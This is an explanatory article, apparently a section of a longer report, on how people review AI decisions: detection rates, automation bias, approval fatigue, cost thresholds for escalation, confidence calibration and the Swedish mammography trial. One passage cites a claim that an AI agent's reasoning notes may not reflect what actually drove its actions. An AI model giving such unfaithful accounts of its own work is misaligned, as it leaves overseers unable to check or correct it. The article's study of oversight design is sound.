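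Leaving some cases with staff also keeps them in practice. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise an AI agent may lose their knowledge of customers' problems, and may become exhausted if they deal only with customers it has frustrated. Mixing supervision with ordinary work avoids this, but supervisors may then be slower to notice a chat that is going wrong. Qi and Wang report that the payments company Klarna publicised a chatbot that did the work of hundreds of customer service agents, then moved to bring back human staff because customers also needed empathy and good service. A company that has dismissed its experienced staff must recruit and train new ones while the software continues to make the decisions.

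## How reviewers catch or miss an algorithm's errors

People who supervise software can correct only the errors they notice, so review is a detection task. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of the software's wrong decisions that they correct, and their false-alarm rate is the share of its right decisions that they overturn. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that finds errors from a more demanding kind, called synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. Finding errors requires a high hit rate, while synergy also requires a low false-alarm rate.

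### When review adds errors

Suppose an insurer's software decides 10,000 claims and gets 400 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, correcting 60 per cent of the wrong decisions (the hit rate) and mistakenly overturning 3 per cent of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The reviewer fixes 240 errors but introduces 288 new ones, so the total rises from 400 to 448. Even with a low false-alarm rate, a reviewer can add more errors than they remove when right decisions far outnumber wrong ones, here by 24 to 1.

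If *e* is the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, review reduces the number of errors when

*e* > *f*/(*h* + *f*)

This reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if the software is wrong in more than about 4.8 per cent of claims. If it were wrong in 10 per cent, the reviewer would correct 600 errors and wrongly change 270 correct decisions, cutting total errors from 1,000 to 670. A company that improves its software may therefore find that its reviewers now introduce more errors than they correct, even though they work as well as before.

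The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Review is still useful at 4 per cent if the errors the reviewer corrects are on average more than 1.2 times as serious as those the reviewer introduces.

A reviewer who needs less suspicion to overturn a decision will catch more wrong decisions (hits) but also overturn more right ones (false alarms). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, treats the level of suspicion needed as a threshold. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average, but some right decisions arouse more than some wrong ones. The table shows what the insurer's reviewer would achieve at five thresholds, if suspicion follows a bell curve for right decisions and the same curve, shifted upwards, for wrong ones.

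| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 80% | 10% | 321 | 960 | 1,039 |
| Low (the example) | 60% | 3% | 240 | 288 | 448 |
| Medium | 42% | 1% | 170 | 96 | 326 |
| High | 34% | 0.5% | 135 | 51 | 316 |
| Very high | 17% | 0.1% | 68 | 10 | 342 |

The reviewer leaves the fewest errors by setting a high threshold for overruling the software, which catches only about a third of its mistakes. Telling reviewers to look harder for errors can therefore leave more errors if they respond by overturning more decisions on slight suspicion. Fear of blame can also raise the threshold if reviewers expect trouble for overruling the software, or lower it if they expect trouble for missing an error.

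Changing the threshold does not help reviewers who cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones. For example, the managers Choi and colleagues studied at a car-parts retailer had nearly equal hit and false-alarm rates. They needed better information, more skill or fewer decisions to review.

### Why hit rates fall

When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer catches a smaller share of them, because a suspicious-looking decision is more likely to be right. In the model behind the table, a reviewer who wants to leave as few errors as possible should catch 51 per cent of them when the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, 34 per cent when it is wrong in 4 per cent, and 14 per cent when it is wrong in 1 per cent. Reviewers also find it harder to keep looking when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 per cent, someone who reviews 50 decisions a day and catches 60 per cent of the errors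 finds one about every three days.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to AI agents. They describe approval fatigue, which can occur when an agent asks its user to approve one step after another. Users who approve most requests stop reading them closely. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, including some developers' accounts of their own work, so it makes the problem plausible but doesn't measure its size.

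Reviewers catch fewer errors when they are short of time. If a proper check takes two minutes and a reviewer has 30 seconds per case, the reviewer can check a quarter of the cases properly and approve the rest unread. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors in the cases they check then catches 15 per cent overall. Reviewers can also check every case quickly by relying on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as signs that a chatbot's answer was accurate, and in which experienced programmers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its automated tests.

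Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, can lower the share of errors reviewers catch even when they have plenty of time. One cause is anchoring. A person who sees the software's answer before forming an opinion is more likely to agree with it.

Reviewers may also have good reasons to check less. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who decide rationally whether to check an AI system's work, and finds that tiny differences in their ability to verify it can lead to sharply different behaviour. Suppose checking a claim takes effort worth $2 to a reviewer, missing an error costs them $100 in lost bonus, and 4 per cent of claims are wrong. A reviewer who would catch 60 per cent of errors saves $2.40 on average per check, which is more than the effort is worth, so they check. A slightly less skilled colleague who would catch 45 per cent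 saves only $1.80, so they approve everything and catch no errors. The company probably loses much more than $100 from each error, so it would want both of them to check.

Finally, reviewers may check less because they feel that somebody else is responsible. The bonus in the example works only if the reviewer expects to answer for a missed error. A reviewer who believes that the software, its supplier or a second reviewer will be blamed has less reason to spend the $2.

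### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offered early evidence that better AI makes people less attentive. In the paper's model, a recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or make the effort to find the right answer. In a simplified version, the recruiter values the effort saved as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy. A recruiter whose AI is right 75 per cent of the time will check its recommendations, while one whose AI is right 85 per cent of the time will not. If checking always finds the right answer, the recruiter with the worse AI makes no mistakes, while the one with the better AI makes mistakes in 15 of every hundred decisions.

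To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform. Each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, looking only for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. One group of recruiters had no AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right almost always, about 85 per cent of the time, or about 75 per cent of the time, and were told which. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, so the results cover only the other 32.

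Recruiters whose AI was 75 per cent accurate spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 seconds for those whose AI was 85 per cent accurate and 20 for those with no AI. They also followed the AI less often than recruiters with the more accurate one. They got about 75 per cent of their yes-or-no decisions right, against 74 per cent with the more accurate AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also gave credit for confidence in right answers, their lead was larger and on the border of statistical significance. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left about 40 in each group, too few to detect a small difference reliably.

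Inattention cannot have been the main problem for the recruiters with the 85 per cent AI, because accepting every recommendation would have made them right 85 per cent of the time. They were right about 11 percentage points less often than that, so for every 100 applications they must have rejected about 11 more good recommendations than they corrected bad ones. Even the recruiters whose AI was almost always right, and who knew this, made the right decision only about 85 per cent of the time. Experienced recruiters gained less than inexperienced ones from this near-perfect AI, but they accounted for most of the benefit of the 75 per cent AI.

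The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that checking always finds the right answer. It therefore implies that algorithm aversion never makes decisions worse, since a recruiter who trusts the AI too little just checks more often. But recruiters without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time, so checking often made the decision worse.

Later research gives more support to Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters paid less attention with better AI than to the finding that they did better with worse AI. Code reviewers at the company that aimed to double its output increasingly approved changes without comment, though they also had more to review. The reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues and the aircraft experiment with American cadets are both consistent with the recruiters' other problem, overruling good advice. A company should therefore not choose worse software to keep its staff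 attentive. With the better AI, Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have lost nothing by paying less attention if they had also stopped overruling it.

### Managers who supervise an "AI employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said that their company gives AI agents names and job titles and places them on the organisation chart. About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to an experiment on whether describing AI this way changes how carefully people check its work.

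Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained deliberate errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. Everyone in a field received the same documents, but one group read that an AI tool had drafted them, another that they were written by ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they were written by Alex, a human employee. Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part, and 813 of those passed an attention check.

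Managers who believed that they were checking a tool's work found about 41 per cent of the errors. About 70 per cent of the passages they flagged were real errors, a share known as precision. The researchers combined the two figures into one score, F1, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

On average, the label made no significant difference to any of the main results. But among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label lowered the F1 score from 0.44 to 0.37 and the hit rate from 37 to about 30 per cent. The human employee's label had no comparable effect.

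Precision also fell among these managers, though the evidence for that is weaker. If they had only become more reluctant to flag errors, they would have flagged fewer false errors as well as fewer real ones, and precision would probably have risen. The results fit better with managers reading less carefully.

The same managers were also more likely to ask for another reviewer (72 per cent against 50 per cent), even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They assigned themselves about 42 per cent of the responsibility for the documents, compared with 51 per cent when the author was a tool, and gave most of the difference to the AI. In interviews, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then blaming Steve for the mistake (HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). One manager told the researchers that colleagues say "Kevin made a mistake" when their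 company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong (Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*). Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that an AI system cannot be accountable because nobody can fire it or give it a performance review.

Passing the documents on was often reasonable, because most managers had found fewer than half of the errors. If a second reviewer independently found the same share of errors as the first, the two stages together would catch about 45 per cent of errors with the "AI employee" label and 49 per cent with the "tool" label. The extra reviews would make up for about half of the drop in errors caught under the "AI employee" label. They would help less if the second reviewer also assumed that someone else had done the checking.

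The main finding concerns a small group. If 23 per cent of the managers who submitted documents came from companies with AI on the chart, there were only about 55 of them for each label. These companies were also larger and more often in technology, but Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the manager's own use of AI did not explain the pattern. Besides the label, the descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and people may check a new tool more closely than a familiar colleague. But managers at other companies read the same descriptions and did not become less careful.

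The researchers marked their March 2026 draft as preliminary. They released a version with a new subtitle in July, and HCAMag's report on that version gives the same fall of about 16 per cent. BCG's summary for managers, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), puts the fall at 18 per cent and omits that it applied only to companies with AI on the chart. Several of the researchers work for BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. The finding that most managers were unaffected matters as much to a company as the fall itself. Calling a chatbot a colleague for the first time may do little, but the effect could grow once the company treats the title as real.

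### When the software is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who is worse than the software at a task may still be able to catch its errors, but will find it much harder. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) shows how large this gap in skill can be. It presents MAI-DxO, a system that starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. On 304 difficult published cases, MAI-DxO was right about 83 per cent of the time, while generalist physicians with access to manuals and online resources were right 36 per cent (Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*). On a separate set of emergency department cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

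The study compared the system with physicians and did not ask them to review its diagnoses. But the figures suggest that a physician who replaced the system's diagnosis whenever their own was different would be right 36 per cent of the time instead of 83. To improve on the system, the physician must recognise which of its diagnoses are wrong and also know the right ones. In the insurer's example, the reviewer only has to spot the error, because if a yes-or-no decision is wrong, the other answer is right.

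Let *r* be the chance that the physician finds the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one. Review then reduces errors when

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/(*e* × *r*)

With *e* at 17 per cent and *r* at 36 per cent, the physician must be about 14 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. The cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average, so *r* may be lower. If *r* is 20 per cent, the ratio must exceed 24, but the insurer's reviewer in the earlier example reached only 20.

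Physicians could avoid this difficulty by investigating their doubts instead of replacing the diagnosis, for example by ordering another test or referring the patient to a specialist. In a hospital they would also have information that the simulation left out, such as a physical examination. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), all the exchanges in the study were in writing, and another system could produce answers missing from a patient's file. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, which could show how much such information matters.

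The emergency cases also show that a reviewer's hit rate is hard to measure. According to Libnanews, clinicians checked 71 of them and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. An organisation that scored reviewers against uncorrected records would count some of their correct overrides as false alarms.

### Forming a judgement before seeing the software's

Reviewers can avoid anchoring if they record their own decision before they see the software's. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, the software is right on 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 per cent of cases, including 80 per cent of those the software gets wrong. The software will still be right in about 69 per cent of the disagreements. If the reviewer's decision always prevailed, accuracy would fall from 90 to 80 per cent, so a disagreement should lead to a closer look,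 not an automatic override.

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's saves no labour, because they work through every case from the beginning. A company could limit this to a random sample or to cases where errors are especially serious. Research on anchoring supports the idea but does not establish how much the hit rate would improve in an office where people review hundreds of cases a week. Staff may also record a careless first answer if they know the software's answer is coming.

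### Planting errors

An organisation can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by inserting known errors into their work, as Wiles and colleagues did in their experiment. Ordinary records include only the errors that somebody found. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires many planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of 25 planted errors, their true rate could easily be anywhere between about 40 and 80 per cent. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. To measure false alarms, the organisation must also include cases it knows to be right, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors must resemble the software's real ones, and the organisation must remove any that reviewers miss before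 they take effect.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they meet errors more often, but neither experiment tested this. In the threshold model, planting can leave more errors overall. If the insurer adds 400 planted errors to its 10,000 claims, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible across the whole pile should lower the threshold. The reviewer would then correct 185 of the software's real errors instead of 135, but would spoil 123 right decisions instead of 51, leaving 339 errors instead of 316. Planted errors are therefore most useful when reviewers have stopped looking, or when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

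### Giving reviewers evidence

Reviewers who see only the software's answer can judge little more than whether it looks plausible. A lack of outside information probably also explains why participants in the Zurich experiment did not single out the algorithm's largest errors. According to Mediafax, physicians in the Microsoft study were right about 22 per cent of the time without reference materials and 36 per cent with them. This suggests how much outside information can improve a person's judgement, although the study did not test reviewing.

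Explanations of how the software reached its answer had no consistent benefit in the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues. A claims handler may learn more from evidence about the case, such as the original photographs of a damaged car, than from a list of the factors that most influenced the software's answer.

More information can make an AI agent's work harder to review. An agent may produce a plan, long notes on its reasoning, and a record of every tool it used, faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues add that the notes may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. They want developers to build interfaces that pause at important points and help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. These pauses would probably work best if they were rare, since frequent requests for approval cause fatigue.

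### Designing the reviewer's job

Checking every case can be dull and ineffective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to make mistakes, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other reviewers. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but did not measure how many wrong grades each one caught.

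Reviewing only doubtful cases can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose that the insurer can identify 2,000 claims that contain 280 of the software's 400 errors. The reviewer with the 60 per cent hit rate and 3 per cent false-alarm rate corrects 168 of these errors and spoils 52 right decisions. This leaves 284 errors in total, compared with 448 when the reviewer checks all 10,000 claims. The reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates are unchanged, but errors now make up 14 per cent of the claims they see, far above the 4.8 per cent at which review begins to help. They also have five times as long for each claim if their hours stay the same. As with Orchard's house valuations, the software must be able to flag its own doubtful cases. Reviewing only these claims also leaves 120 errors among the rest, so the company still needs to check a random sample of those.

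Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them between tasks, and helping them keep skills they no longer use at work, but did not test these measures. Wiles and colleagues propose that each AI agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, and that companies set minimum standards for review so that asking for a second reviewer does not replace careful checking. In their experiment, managers checked less when they felt less responsible, which suggests why an owner might help, but no group had a named owner. Ownership could also lead reviewers to overturn too many decisions, because an owner who is punished for every missed error but not for false alarms has a reason to overturn decisions that are probably right.

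## How much review is worth its cost

Reviewing only the insurer's doubtful claims left fewer errors than reviewing every claim, but that calculation ignored the cost of the reviewer's time and the money lost to each error. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong about a case, *h* and *f* the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates, *L* the loss that a correction avoids, *F* the loss from spoiling a right decision, and *c* the cost of one review. The case is worth sending to a person if

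*p* · *h* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *F*

The left-hand side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on average. The right-hand side is the cost of the review plus the average loss from right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *f* · *F*) / (*h* · *L* + *f* · *F*)

Suppose the insurer's reviewer still has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, either kind of error costs $500, and a review costs $6. The threshold is 21/315, so a claim is worth reviewing only if the chance that the software got it wrong is more than about 6.7 per cent. The software gets 4 per cent of its 10,000 claims wrong, so reviewing them all would leave the insurer $84,000 worse off than reviewing none. It gets 14 per cent of the 2,000 doubtful claims wrong, and reviewing only those would gain the insurer $46,200.

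A simpler rule ignores the reviewer's mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyses an AI agent that should pass a case to a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. At the insurer's prices, the agent would send a person every claim it had more than a 1.2 per cent chance of getting wrong. Reviewing claims with a 1.2 to 6.7 per cent chance of error would lose money, because a real reviewer misses some errors and adds others.

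The hit rate also varies between cases, and a claim that confuses the software may confuse the reviewer too. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions with advice from different algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that advice changes their decisions only when they are unsure, and they did better with it than people alone or any algorithm alone. An organisation should therefore find out which cases its reviewers judge well, as well as which ones its software gets wrong.

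### Confidence scores that are wrong

The most common way to apply the rule is a confidence threshold. The software estimates how likely it is to be right, and cases below the threshold go to a person. For yes-or-no decisions, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. The software accepts cases with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends those in between to reviewers. In the paper's simulations, widening the middle band eventually brings little further benefit.

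The method fails if the scores are wrong. Suppose the software estimates a 3 per cent chance of error for a group of claims that are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The insurer skips the review and gives up $10.50 per claim. If the software instead estimates 10 per cent for claims that are wrong 3 per cent of the time, the insurer loses $11.55 on each review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or readers would call a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers used these choices to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80 per cent against a true accuracy of 78 per cent.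 But its estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of comment, so a company that checked only the average would have missed both errors.

Models can learn the cost calculation more easily than they learn to estimate *p*. After training on worked examples, one model in the study chose correctly almost every time when the researchers told it how accurate predictions were for that type of case. Without that information, it made up its own estimates and chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time.

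These were not the strongest models available in 2026, but better models do not reliably solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two leading models gave better confidence estimates than a human tester on multiple-choice questions, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Comparing confidence scores with known outcomes helps to correct them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that four models stated in words differed from their actual accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while the gap for scores corrected against known answers was 3 to 11 points. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, or deciding which posts break a platform's rules. They trained a small separate model to predict from several signals when the language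 model would be right, and it chose cases for review at lower cost than existing uncertainty measures did. They also found that asking the language model to reason step by step inflated its confidence.

The known cases should come from the organisation's own work. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an AI judge that passes uncertain cases to a stronger one, with the threshold set on a small labelled sample of the actual workload. If no threshold meets the accuracy target, every case goes to the stronger judge. An insurer could use the same method to decide which claims go to its reviewers, and would need a new sample whenever the mix of claims or the software changed.

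### Value limits, random samples and second reviewers

A value limit sends every case above a certain amount to a person and needs no confidence score. But a high value does not by itself make review worthwhile, because a larger claim raises the loss from a spoiled decision as well as the loss from a missed error. If the two losses are equal, the insurer's threshold for review never falls below about 4.8 per cent, so a $100,000 claim with a 4 per cent chance of being wrong is not worth reviewing.

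Value limits work when missed errors cost much more than false alarms. If the insurer cannot recover a wrong payment of $5,000 but can correct a wrongly refused one for $500, the threshold falls to 0.7 per cent. Customers who know the limit may split a large claim into smaller ones, so the insurer has to add up related claims.

The cost of an error can also set the confidence threshold below which a person checks the software's output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads financial documents, and shows that different fields need different thresholds. Suppose a check costs $1 and 2 per cent of checked fields are still wrong. If an error in the payment amount costs $500, a person should check the amount whenever the software's confidence is below 97.8 per cent. If an error in a delivery note costs $5, a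 person should check the note only when confidence is below 78 per cent.

A random sample shows what is going wrong among the cases that nobody reviews, which neither method does. Among the insurer's 8,000 unflagged claims, 1.5 per cent are wrong. A careful check of 400 of them would find about six errors, which would put the true rate between about 0.7 and 3.2 per cent, safely below the threshold. Checking the sample would cost more than correcting those errors would save, and the insurer would be paying the difference for information about the error rate.

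A sample misleads if ordinary reviewers check it at their usual speed. The reviewer in the example would correct 0.9 per cent of the unflagged claims and wrongly change another 3 per cent, so the insurer would see an override rate of almost 4 per cent and think the software much worse than it is. An expert should therefore decide the sampled claims that the reviewer wants to change and check some that the reviewer approved. Samples also tend to miss rare, expensive errors. If one claim in 5,000 involves serious fraud, a sample of 400 will usually contain none.

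An organisation can use two reviewers for the riskiest cases. A claim is less likely to be wrong once one reviewer has approved it, so for the insurer a second review at the same price is worthwhile only if the claim had more than about a 15 per cent chance of being wrong before the first. This assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A second review adds less if the second reviewer sees the first's verdict or tends to miss the same errors.

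### Mammograms in Sweden

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women screened have cancer. In a Swedish trial, software decided which mammograms received a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the final results.

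The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists looked at these marks after first reading the image without them. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) had already reported the number of readings and of cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

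| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports almost the same saving in the interim results on the first 80,000 women. In those results, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with a risk score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7.

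These figures show why the second reading was worth more at the top of the scale. Even if a second radiologist had doubled the number of cancers found among mammograms scored 1 to 7, each extra cancer would have taken about 5,000 readings, or more than 80 hours at a minute each. Among mammograms scored 10, a second radiologist who raised the number by only a tenth would have needed about 140 readings for each extra cancer.

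Whether women benefited is less certain. Cancers between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial aimed to show that AI was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did. The rates work out to about 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. The share of cancers found at screening would have risen to about 78 per cent even if the number between screenings had not fallen at all.

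The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and finding them early can make treatment easier. Others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but the AI group also had 68 cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group.

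The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot separate the effect of directing radiologists' attention from the effect of the marks on the images. Lång and colleagues also expected the score itself to make radiologists more likely to call back women in the high-risk group and less likely to call back the rest. All 16 radiologists worked at one hospital unit and most had more than five years' experience, so less experienced readers might do worse alone. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that national screening in Denmark also found more cancers with AI while cutting reading work by a third, though that programme did not randomise women.

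Cutting readings by 44 per cent saves much less than 44 per cent of radiologists' time, because they spend most of it on other work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9 per cent of the work of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of the reading time, or 3.3 full-time posts across the country. If the share of women called back rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the extra examinations would need about 4.5 posts and cancel the saving. In the Swedish trial, 83 more women were called back in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. At an hour each, the Norwegian estimate, their examinations would take up about a tenth of the roughly 800 hours saved on reading.

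### When AI output grows faster than reviewers' time

The number of mammograms depends on how many women attend screening, but an AI system that writes code or letters can multiply the work its reviewers receive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats the load on reviewers as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs, and examines when that load will exceed the hours available. Suppose a team spends 400 of its 500 hours a month on review. If output grows by 5 per cent a month and the team's hours by 1 per cent, the team runs out of time within six months. If drafts also get longer, so that each takes 2 per cent more time to review every month, the team runs out within four months.

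Delays become serious well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory, in which the average wait before a reviewer starts on a case is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*

where ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, *m* the average time per case, and *v* a measure of how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). If cases take ten minutes on average and *v* is 1, the wait is 40 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time and 190 minutes for one who is busy 95 per cent of the time. A 19 per cent increase in cases makes the wait almost five times as long.

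AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the wait if it makes task times vary more. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of tasks contain an error that somebody must repair, which brings the average to 51 minutes. If the workload would keep a manual team busy 60 per cent of the time, the wait is about 50 minutes by hand and 60 minutes with AI, because a few long repairs delay the tasks behind them. AI shortens the wait only if the manual team would be busy more than about 76 per cent of the time.

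A queue also changes which cases are worth reviewing, because every minute spent on one case delays the rest. If that delay raises the cost of the insurer's review from $6 to $20, the threshold rises from 6.7 to 11 per cent. A sensible reviewer then checks fewer cases and spends less time on each, even when not tired. This is dangerous because busy periods often bring riskier cases. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in their model, the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 per cent, so reviewers let through many drafts they would previously have checked.

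Software companies have already had this problem. At the company whose technology chief wanted to double output, He and colleagues found that the number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval than similar changes by the same developers.

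The same pressure appears elsewhere. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that AI agents were submitting more than 17 million sets of code changes a month on the platform GitHub in June 2026. It also cites a comparison by Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, of each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. From the lowest to the highest, the median time in review rose more than fivefold and the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose by 31 per cent, though other things may also have changed at those companies. In a survey of reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61 per cent called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 26 per cent called them a major one.

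Adding AI reviewers may not be enough to help developers keep up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational, found that developers who used AI reviewers reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the longest review queues may have been the first to try AI reviewers.

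An organisation with too few reviewers can gain more by reviewing the riskiest cases first. Suppose the insurer's reviewer has time for only 1,000 of the 2,000 doubtful claims. Reviewing them in order of arrival gains about $23,100. If the software can pick out the 1,000 riskiest, and these are wrong 20 per cent of the time, reviewing them gains $42,000. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review and keeping track of what goes unchecked, so that changes do not miss review simply because the queue is too long.

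The alternative is to produce less. The web browser project Ladybird now accepts code changes only from its own maintainers. A company could limit how many drafts each team may submit, or require the person who used the AI to check its output first. That check moves work back to the author, who knows what the draft was meant to do but may be too attached to it to see its faults.

### Central pools and reviewers inside departments

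The main argument for a central review pool is that it shortens queues. Suppose five departments each have a reviewer who is busy 90 per cent of the time with ten-minute cases. With the same variation as before, a case waits 90 minutes on average. The formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use implies that merging five equal queues cuts the wait to a fifth, or 18 minutes, because a reviewer in one department no longer sits idle while cases pile up in another. The gain is small if the departments are all busy at the same time, as at the end of the quarter.

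Workloads are uneven across Norway's breast centres. One centre with two radiologist posts screened 15,935 women in 2024, while another with ten posts screened 20,598. Screen reading took 21 per cent of radiologists' time at the first and 5 per cent at the second. In the Swedish trial, one unit in Malmö read the mammograms from all four screening sites. The trial did not compare this with local reading, but mammograms suit pooled reading because nearly everything a reader needs is in the image, which can be sent anywhere.

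A pool does worse when reviewers need information that only the department has. Suppose a pooled reviewer costs the insurer $4 per claim instead of $6, but does not know the local repair shops and so has a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. On the doubtful claims, the pooled reviewer gains $13.80 per claim and the local reviewer gains $23.10. The pool is better only if the shorter wait is worth more than $9.30 per claim. If the two reviewers were equally accurate, the pool would be better even without the shorter wait.

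Departments can also put pressure on their own reviewers. A reviewer who reports to the head of sales may hesitate to block a letter that the sales team wants to send, while a central reviewer risks less by blocking it. But a central reviewer who never hears from the customer may not learn which approvals went wrong. Departments can correct this by reporting outcomes to the central reviewers.

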